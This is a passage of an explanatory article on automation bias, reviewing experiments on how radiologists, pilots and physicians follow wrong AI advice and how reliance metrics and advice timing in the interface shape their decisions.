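# How interface design shapes decisions made with AI advice

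## What automation bias is and what an interface controls

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available evidence, including one's own correct judgement. A radiologist shows it when she thinks a lesion is harmless but records a more alarming category after seeing it on the screen. Researchers first described the effect in aviation and later found it in medicine. Its strength depends partly on the interface, which is everything the user sees and hears from the system and every way the user can respond to it.

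A 2023 experiment shows how large the effect can get. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard code that helps doctors decide the patient's next steps. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers suggested a wrong category for 12 of the other 40. The table gives the average share of mammograms that each group categorized correctly.

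| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

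These percentages do not carry over to a clinic. The AI was simulated, and no patient's care depended on the answers. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. It is unclear whether radiologists in a clinic would miss more or fewer of the AI's mistakes. Readers who kept noticing mistakes may have grown warier, in which case rarer mistakes would slip past more people, but a radiologist with a real patient may also look harder. The researchers also acknowledged, according to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging, that they did not compare these readings with readings made without AI. The data therefore cannot show how much of the gap between 80% and 20% comes from the harm of wrong advice and how much from the help of right advice.

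*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on brain scans that does include the unaided comparison. Nine readers each read 20 cases twice, once with the AI's marks and once without. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings with AI and 18 without, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected people fully only in this one, and with 30 readings per group that could easily be luck.

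### The terms

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, divides the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. Other terms describe how people respond to advice in general.

- A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. A pilot makes one by shutting down the engine that the computer names while the gauges show that the other engine is failing.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A radiologist makes one by passing over a cancer on an image that the AI left unmarked.
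- Over-reliance is following advice when it is wrong, as the mammogram readers did when they adopted a false category.
- Under-reliance is rejecting advice when it is right. The same readers did this too: even with a correct suggestion in front of them, they chose another category about one time in five.
- Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A reader who keeps the 28 good suggestions and throws out the 12 bad ones has it.
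- User agency is the user's ability to form their own judgement, understand what the system contributed, and refuse it at a reasonable cost. A radiologist has it if she can reach her own category, see which part of the image moved the AI, and overrule it without filling in a form each time.

Over-reliance and under-reliance need separate counts because reducing one can increase the other. A warning that makes users suspicious of everything will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, possibly without leading to more correct decisions. User agency is separate from both, since someone who accepts every suggestion from a very good system will usually be right but may have no agency at all.

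### From the control room to the cockpit

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the underlying problem in process plants and aircraft. She argued that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not automate and the job of monitoring the machine, which people do badly. Drawing on earlier vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.

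Operators find it harder still to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, because the plant uses a computer to decide faster and take more into account than they can. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also expected operators to lose skills that they no longer practised, and she noted that an interface ideal for normal running can hide a fault as it develops. An operator who disagrees with the computer can find where their reasoning differs only if the computer works by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow.

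Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier measured this in the first experiment of the NASA report. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

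An Aviation Today article (2000) about a study by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, with the same number of students, said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. That seems fair for rare events. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group in Skitka's report responded correctly to 88.67 and the unaided group to 83.68. The aid was worth having, but it also led to errors that hardly anyone made without it. Most design problems in this field involve the same trade-off, so removing the aid is seldom the answer.

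Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively looking for information. Because students in a laboratory might not care enough, the researchers also tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays. When the pilots described how they had reached a decision, they tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there, so an audit that relies on interviews may record cues the interface never showed.

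People can also rely on a machine too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls over-reliance "misuse" and the opposite failure "disuse", which *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes as under-using automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Such refusal overlaps with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice that often begins after people have seen it err.

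Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This moves part of the blame from the operator to the people who designed the job, including interface designers.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed four main causes of automation bias: reduced attention, the wish to save effort, the authority people grant the system, and a sense that the system shares responsibility. The evidence for them is very uneven.

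Reduced attention has the most evidence. Skitka's comparison of aided and unaided students tested it directly, because both groups faced the same six unannounced events. Sánchez describes a similar finding in breast screening, from an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye-tracking showed that readers fixated less on these cases and looked at them for less time. The size of the drop is uncertain because the group was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test set, but its direction agrees with the simulator results.

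People might make commission errors because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look and give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving written scenarios to 200 students in three groups. In one scenario, the flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show engine 2 failing, and the student has to choose which engine to shut down. Each question stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1. The average scores were 0.01 for the aircraft scenario, −0.01 for a car scenario and 0.04 for a nuclear plant scenario. When both sources were equally in view, students as a group had no preference for the computer, and the stated reliability strongly influenced their choices. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to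 look at the contrary evidence.

That is good news for interface designers, since it is easier to put a gauge next to an instruction than to change how people weigh the two. But the inference uses answers to written questions, given in calm conditions, to explain behavior in a busy simulator. It also fits the mammogram results less well, because those radiologists already had the contrary evidence in front of them, in the image they were reading. Unlike a gauge reading, a mammogram needs interpreting, and a suggested category may change what the radiologist takes a shadow to be, though none of these experiments tested that.

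Some apparent deference to automated aids may instead be a preference for acting, since the aids mostly recommend doing something. In the car and nuclear scenarios, one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing. Students leaned towards whichever source recommended action, sometimes even when the stated reliabilities favoured the other.

Saving effort is the most natural explanation for automation bias, but it has the least direct support. The scenario results fit it, since checking took the students no effort there and the bias disappeared. In the simulator, though, students with the aid found the task just as hard as students without it, reported trying just as hard, and did no better with the joystick. A proper test would vary only how much work it takes to check the advice, which Skitka's simulator experiments did not do.

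The idea that machines carry special authority looks doubtful. Skitka's students underestimated their aid: they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they followed most of the wrong ones anyway. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice under the name of either an AI system or a human expert. It damaged their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. People may still defer to advice from any source that seems competent. In the simulator, the more strongly students believed that the aid made them accurate, the more errors of both kinds they made. Those who thought the aid failed more often made fewer. (Skitka's summary puts this last point the other way round, which does not fit the negative correlations in her own table.)

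A sense of shared responsibility correlates strongly with errors, but most of the measures tested to reduce those errors failed. Students who felt that the aid had taken some responsibility from them made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Skitka then tested 48 students working alone and 96 working in crews of two. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling participants that they must check every instruction, nor adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. Only teaching participants about the two errors beforehand helped, cutting commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not change omission errors.

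Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. In the RSNA release, Dratsch suggests making radiologists feel accountable as one safeguard against automation bias. The results with pilots are a reason to doubt that an on-screen notice would make radiologists feel that way.

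### What the interface controls

An interface designer controls five things, and the experiments above include examples of each. The designer usually has no say over the model's error rate, the user's workload or training, or who is held accountable for mistakes.

- Content: which information appears, and whether the evidence against the advice appears with it. What the system leaves out counts as well, since the breast-screening readers looked less at images where the AI had marked nothing.
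- Timing: whether the advice arrives before or after the user has reached a judgement. A category that comes first can act as an anchor, a starting value that pulls the user's own answer towards it.
- Form: whether the advice is a verdict, a number, a highlighted region or a sound, and how much it stands out. The mammography interface had a heatmap over the image, which it could also display switched off. Skitka worried about aids so "psychologically 'loud'" that people stop noticing anything else.
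- Stated certainty: how sure the system appears. The scenario students had a reliability figure for each source and made good use of it. Dratsch proposes showing radiologists the probability of each output, which would help only if the figures are accurate and the reader acts on them.
- The cost of refusing: the clicks, time, written reasons and awkwardness that stand between the user and a different answer. If accepting takes one click and overruling takes a paragraph, a tired user has a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the patient.

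## Measuring whether an interface changes decisions

A designer who changes the timing, form or stated certainty of AI advice needs to find out whether users then decide differently, and whether they decide better. A proper test compares similar users on cases whose right answer the testers already know. Watching people use the finished product will not show whether the interface changed their decisions, because a radiologist who agrees with the AI might have reached the same view alone. Comparing a hospital that buys the new interface with one that doesn't has a similar problem, because the two also differ in staff, patients and workload. The test has four steps.

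1. Randomise users between interfaces. Chance decides who gets which version, so large enough groups will be alike in skill and in their attitude to AI. Everyone should see the same cases with the same advice, so that only the interface differs. One more group, which the mammography experiment lacked, should work without any advice.
2. Record each user's judgement before and after the advice. The user answers the case alone, sees what the AI suggests, and answers again.
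3. Plant known errors. A system that is right 95% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 200 cases, and the user alone would get some of those ten wrong too. That leaves very few cases in which the advice could talk a user out of a right answer. Planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, and there should not be so many that users become warier than they would be at work.
4. Keep planting errors after release. Users get used to a system, and its makers update it, so a result from launch week may not hold a year later. Testers can mix old, settled cases into the normal queue and reveal the right answer once the user has decided. The wrong advice then never touches a real patient or applicant.

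The last step is the least studied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that researchers have hardly explored how reliance develops over time.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that unless users answer once before seeing the advice, researchers cannot tell whether they recognised good advice or already agreed with it. They took this two-step design from research on human advice, where a "judge" decides, hears an advisor and decides again. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that users may anchor on the answer they have just given. Asking for a first answer is also a mild form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before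 they can see or accept advice. A two-step test therefore probably makes users look more independent of the advice than they would be at work.

A test that makes people answer before they see the advice will also tend to miss omission errors. The breast-screening readers looked less at cancers that the AI had left unmarked, but a reader who has to answer before seeing the marks has no reason to look less. If a product shows its advice immediately, the test should include a group that sees it immediately too, so that testers can compare that group's accuracy with that of the group that had no advice. This comparison doesn't show who changed their mind, but it measures the effect that users will experience.

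### What agreement rates and trust scores miss

The simplest measure is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. This measure includes cases where the user would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, a user alone is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 56% of cases and both wrong on 6%, so they will agree on 62% before the user sees any advice.

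The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only the cases where the user first disagreed with the AI. It is the share of those cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer. But neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so a user who accepts every answer, including planted errors, scores 100% on both.

Trust questionnaires have a different weakness. They measure an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank advisor but still follows the advice because it seems the best option available. Someone can also generally trust an advisor but reject a particular suggestion. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice, so Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

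In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow the AI's advice. But the scores correlated only weakly with how often participants used the AI's explanations in their final decisions (r = 0.26, or about 7% of the variation). Participants who used more of the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores. An interface that sent more users to the evidence might therefore improve decisions but lower trust scores.

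### Measures that count changes of mind

For numerical answers, researchers can use weight of advice. This is the distance a user moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 45% has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Cases where the advice equals the first answer drop out because the formula would divide by zero. Like the switch fraction, weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was correct, so testers should calculate it separately for correct advice and planted errors.

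For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures with correctness built in.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong.

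A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) states that a case counts toward the denominator whatever the user does next.

Both measures leave out cases where the user and the AI started with the same answer, because researchers can't tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes those cases. It counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the user had already made the same mistake alone. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the newer method, ten used the traditional one, and two used a third based on how far the technology dominates its users. Two papers that report "over-reliance" can therefore mean different things by it.

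### Two interfaces with the same score

In a hypothetical set of 200 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 160 and the user, answering without it, is right on 140. Both are right on 112 cases, only the AI on 48, only the user on 28, and neither on 12. If the user never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the interface can affect the user's final answer only on the 76 cases where the two disagree.

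With interface A, the user switches to the AI's answer in 36 of the 48 cases where the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 14 of the 28 cases where it is wrong. With interface B, the user switches in 29 of the 48 cases and keeps their own answer in 21 of the 28.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 162 of 200 | 162 of 200 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 174 of 200 (87%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
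| Switch fraction | 50 of 76 (66%) | 36 of 76 (47%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 36 of 48 (75%) | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 14 of 28 (50%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Right answers lost | 14 | 7 |

The user is equally accurate with either interface, getting 22 more cases right than when working alone and two more than the AI alone. But A corrects more of the user's mistakes and also turns twice as many of the user's right answers into wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two changes to a system can look equally effective even when one makes users override the AI more often and the other makes them override it less. Users agree with the AI more often with A than with B, but a manager who treats agreement as a sign of success would pick A for the wrong reason.

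There are reasons to prefer B. Schemmer and colleagues think it makes a major ethical difference whether the AI's advice led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway. The tie also holds only while the AI's accuracy stays the same. If accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, but the AI's mistakes remained unrelated to the user's and users kept switching at the same rates, A would produce 139 right answers, one fewer than the user alone, and B would produce about 148. If accuracy rose to 90% instead, A would lead by about 174 to 169. Real users may change their habits when an AI gets worse, but only if they notice.

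*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern in a real experiment. It compared explanations that show example cases with explanations that list the features behind the AI's answer. Relative AI reliance was higher with examples, though the plausible range for the gain was 0.3% to 32.9%. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than without them.

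Even a score with "appropriate reliance" in its name can mislead if it combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, which the overall score alone could easily suggest.

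Measuring relative self-reliance takes a lot of data. In the example it rests on 28 cases out of 200, so a test with 20 cases per user would contain about three. Testers can get more by planting wrong advice on cases that people usually get right alone, which they can identify from the results of the group without advice. They will still need to pool many users before they can be confident in a difference like the one between A and B.

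It may also be impossible to score high on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, a user's best policy is to follow the AI every time, provided it is better than the user on average. Someone who did so would have a relative self-reliance of zero without having reasoned badly. In the example, that policy would get 160 cases right, only two fewer than people got right with either interface.

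*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It separates the loss from following advice too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, using a rational decision-maker's performance on the same task as the benchmark. This distinction helps explain the tie between interfaces A and B. When the user and the AI disagreed, A's user switched to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where it was right and 50% of those where it was wrong, compared with 60% and 25% for B's user. B's user was better at telling right advice from wrong, but A's user made up for this by switching more often, which helped because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

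None of these figures shows whether the advice was useful. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations based on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance at the AI's own task often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians. A doctor struggling to choose a treatment gains little from an AI that names a disease she has already recognised, even if she relies on it appropriately.

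### How much evidence users ask for

Signal detection theory offers a standard way to separate how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real targets, such as scans with a tumour, to which a person says yes. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of the other cases to which they also say yes. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

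decision criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z of 50% is 0, Z of 84% is about 1 and Z of 16% is about −1. A higher d′ means the person distinguishes the cases better. The criterion c is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. It is positive for someone cautious and negative for someone who says yes easily.

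Two hypothetical radiologists each read 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without. The first finds 69 of the tumours and raises 7 false alarms. The second finds 93 and raises 31. Both are right on 81% of the scans and have a d′ of about 2. But the first has a criterion of about +0.5 and misses 31 tumours, while the second has a criterion of about −0.5 and sends 31 healthy people for more tests. An interface could shift a radiologist from one criterion to the other without changing their accuracy.

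The formulas also work for reliance if right advice counts as the target and switching counts as saying yes. In the 200-case example, interface A's user then has a d′ of 0.67 and a criterion of −0.34, while B's user has a d′ of 0.94 and a criterion of +0.21. This means B's user is better at telling right advice from wrong and less inclined to switch.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied the theory to the task itself. They recruited members of the British public online and analysed results from 290 of them. Each participant saw sets of 16 words, some misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. Participants did ten trials with feedback and then ten without. The advice came from stored GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

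One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation. The first received it alone, the second with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used a "hypothesis-driven" interface, which let participants explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gave no recommendation. The table gives each AI group's decision criterion relative to the group without AI.

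| Interface | Difference in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration tool | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. All three kinds of recommendation lowered the evidence threshold, so participants said yes more readily. The threshold dropped most with the explanation, which designers often add to make users more critical.

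Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it is less clear whether it does harm. The baseline criterion of 1.16 was very cautious, so people who received recommendations were still reluctant to say yes, though less so than at baseline. On a word puzzle, that may even be an improvement. In the paper's example of a forensic analyst matching suspects to files, a lower threshold means more false accusations, so the shift would matter even if the analyst's accuracy stayed the same.

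The case for the hypothesis-driven interface is also weaker than it might appear from the table. Its criterion was 0.09 below that of the group without AI and 0.10 above that of the group with a plain recommendation. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the experiment does not firmly establish which group it resembles. The interface was also the slowest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

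The paper concludes that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. The participants were lay people doing puzzles, so this result provides little evidence about radiologists or detectives.

The two groups that received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further between the first ten trials and the last ten, while the group without AI and the hypothesis-driven group did not. This is some of the best evidence for planting errors after release, because it suggests that users' standards can change as they get used to a system. But the evidence covers only about 35 minutes of use, and nobody knows whether the drift would continue, level off or reverse over months.

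Testers need enough cases per person to use these formulas, because Z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, and a user who sees only five real targets can easily find all of them. When that happens, testers have to adjust the rates or pool users, and they should choose a method before they see the results.

### Wrong advice from a machine and from a person

Researchers can measure how wrong advice affects decisions by planting errors in it. This does not establish automation bias, which by definition requires that the advice has its effect because it comes from a machine.

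A 2025 clinical trial in Pakistan shows the difficulty. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), alongside their usual sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning.

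Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors may have lowered performance more among physicians who read the wrong advice than the averages suggest.

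Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to an LLM's mistakes after a 20-hour course. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not measure how much it helped. The same research group later tested a behavioural nudge against such errors in a second trial.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that any wrong information would lower physicians' scores. A mistaken referral letter or an out-of-date textbook would presumably do so too, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection matters because the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. Both groups got their advice from the same chatbot, so the gap measures the effect of getting wrong rather than correct advice and cannot measure a preference for machines. Part of the gap may also exist because correct advice on the same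 three cases helped the control group.

To test whether the AI label itself matters, researchers could give physicians the same recommendations, with and without errors, and tell half of them that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced colleague. Suppose the errors lower physicians' performance by 14 points under the AI label. If the drop is also 14 points under the colleague's name, physicians are vulnerable to bad advice whatever its source. If it is only 6, the other 8 points come from the belief that a machine produced the advice. A third group with no advice would show how much of each drop comes from errors misleading physicians and how much from the lack of correct advice.

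In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run the labelling part of this design on chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice that was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

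Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI did not significantly change accuracy in either group or the effect of wrong advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice misled them just as much, so a survey of their opinions would have wrongly suggested that they were more cautious.

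Physicians differed widely in how they responded to wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received it, and another 28% never did. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. Some of this variation is chance, since each person saw only two cases with wrong advice. It would still be useful to know whether an interface helps the most easily misled users or only those who would have caught the error anyway, which an average cannot show.

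These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu but do not quite settle the question. With eight cases per person, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. Participants also received a fixed piece of advice with every X-ray, whereas the physicians in Pakistan chose whether to consult fluent text from a chatbot. The label might matter more there, and repeating the trial with a colleague's name on the same text would be inexpensive.

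A wrong diagnosis harms a patient equally whether automation bias or ordinary trust in advice led to it, but the cause affects which remedy a designer should choose. If physicians follow wrong advice from anyone who seems competent, a banner labeling the advice as AI-generated will probably achieve little. Making the advice easy to check against the X-ray would work better.

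## Deciding when advice appears and whether it gives a verdict

How closely a physician examines an X-ray, and so how well she can check AI advice against it, depends partly on what she sees first on the screen. The presentation mode is the order and form in which the user receives advice. Designers can choose from five main modes.

- Advice first: the system shows its answer together with the case.
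- Own judgement first: the user answers, then sees the advice and may revise.
- Advice on request: the user presses a button to see the advice.
- A ranked list or preselected default: the system offers several answers in order, or fills one in for the user to change.
- Evidence without a verdict: the system sets out what counts for and against each answer and recommends none.

Anchoring explains much of the difference between showing advice immediately and holding it back. Users can anchor on the AI's answer or, if they judge first, on their own, so holding the advice back may only replace one anchor with another.

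### Advice first

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how much an AI's estimates influenced 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

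The experts were more accurate with the AI. Without the countdown, their average error was 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 alone. With the countdown, it was 12.2 with the AI and 15.3 alone. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier number had a weight of 0.55. With the countdown, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50, so experts relied on the AI a little more when hurried.

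The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. The paper's abstract reports this as a 7% "automation bias rate", but that is a share of all assessments, so the share of right answers that experts gave up must be higher. In another 29 assessments, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The gap between 38 and 29 could be chance, but the AI clearly did less for the decision at 25% than the fall in average error would suggest.

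Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. Their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The researchers describe the difference but do not test its significance.

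The two-week gap is a bigger problem. Experts often give different numbers when they look at the same image twice, and some would have crossed the 25% line without any AI. No group repeated the task alone, so nobody knows how many. The weight of 0.44 is uncertain for a similar reason. The AI's number and the expert's second estimate both track the true percentage, so they would agree to some extent even if the expert ignored the AI.

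### Own judgement first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the first two modes directly. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI rated its confidence in each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's ratings from the start. The other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

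The triangle provides a test of anchoring, because findings just above and just below 60% have almost the same AI confidence, but only those above the line have a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start recorded 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, an increase of 28 percentage points. Those who judged first recorded 25% and 40%, an increase of 15 points. Part of this smaller increase must come from the X-rays themselves, because these radiologists changed almost nothing after the triangles appeared. The triangle probably accounts for much of the difference between the two increases.

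Judging first reduced agreement with the AI whether the AI was right or wrong. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, those who judged first were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw the AI from the start. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 66% and 62%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 90% for judging first and 91% for advice first. (Accuracy is a blunt measure here. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing at all would have scored 93%.)

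The reason is that the radiologists who judged first hardly used the advice, revising only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI had disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Since the AI was better than the radiologists on most measures, ignoring it made their diagnoses worse. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) describes such a user as anchored in their own prediction. The AI has done its analysis separately, and the user has to make sense of the result after finishing their own analysis.

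Judging first did not slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though individual radiologists varied widely. The order made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI on critical findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, 67% of diagnoses in the advice-first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the judge-first group. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating. But it fits the idea that the AI's answer most influences people who are not looking closely.

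*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar pattern. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed the AI but had little effect on how well they told right advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, and when participants overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

If people seldom revise their first answer, somebody else could settle the disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides whenever they differ. Nobody sees advice, so the AI cannot anchor anyone. If p is the accuracy of each person, q is the accuracy of the AI, and all their mistakes are unrelated, then on yes-or-no cases:

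accuracy = p × q + p × (1 − q) × p + (1 − p) × q × p

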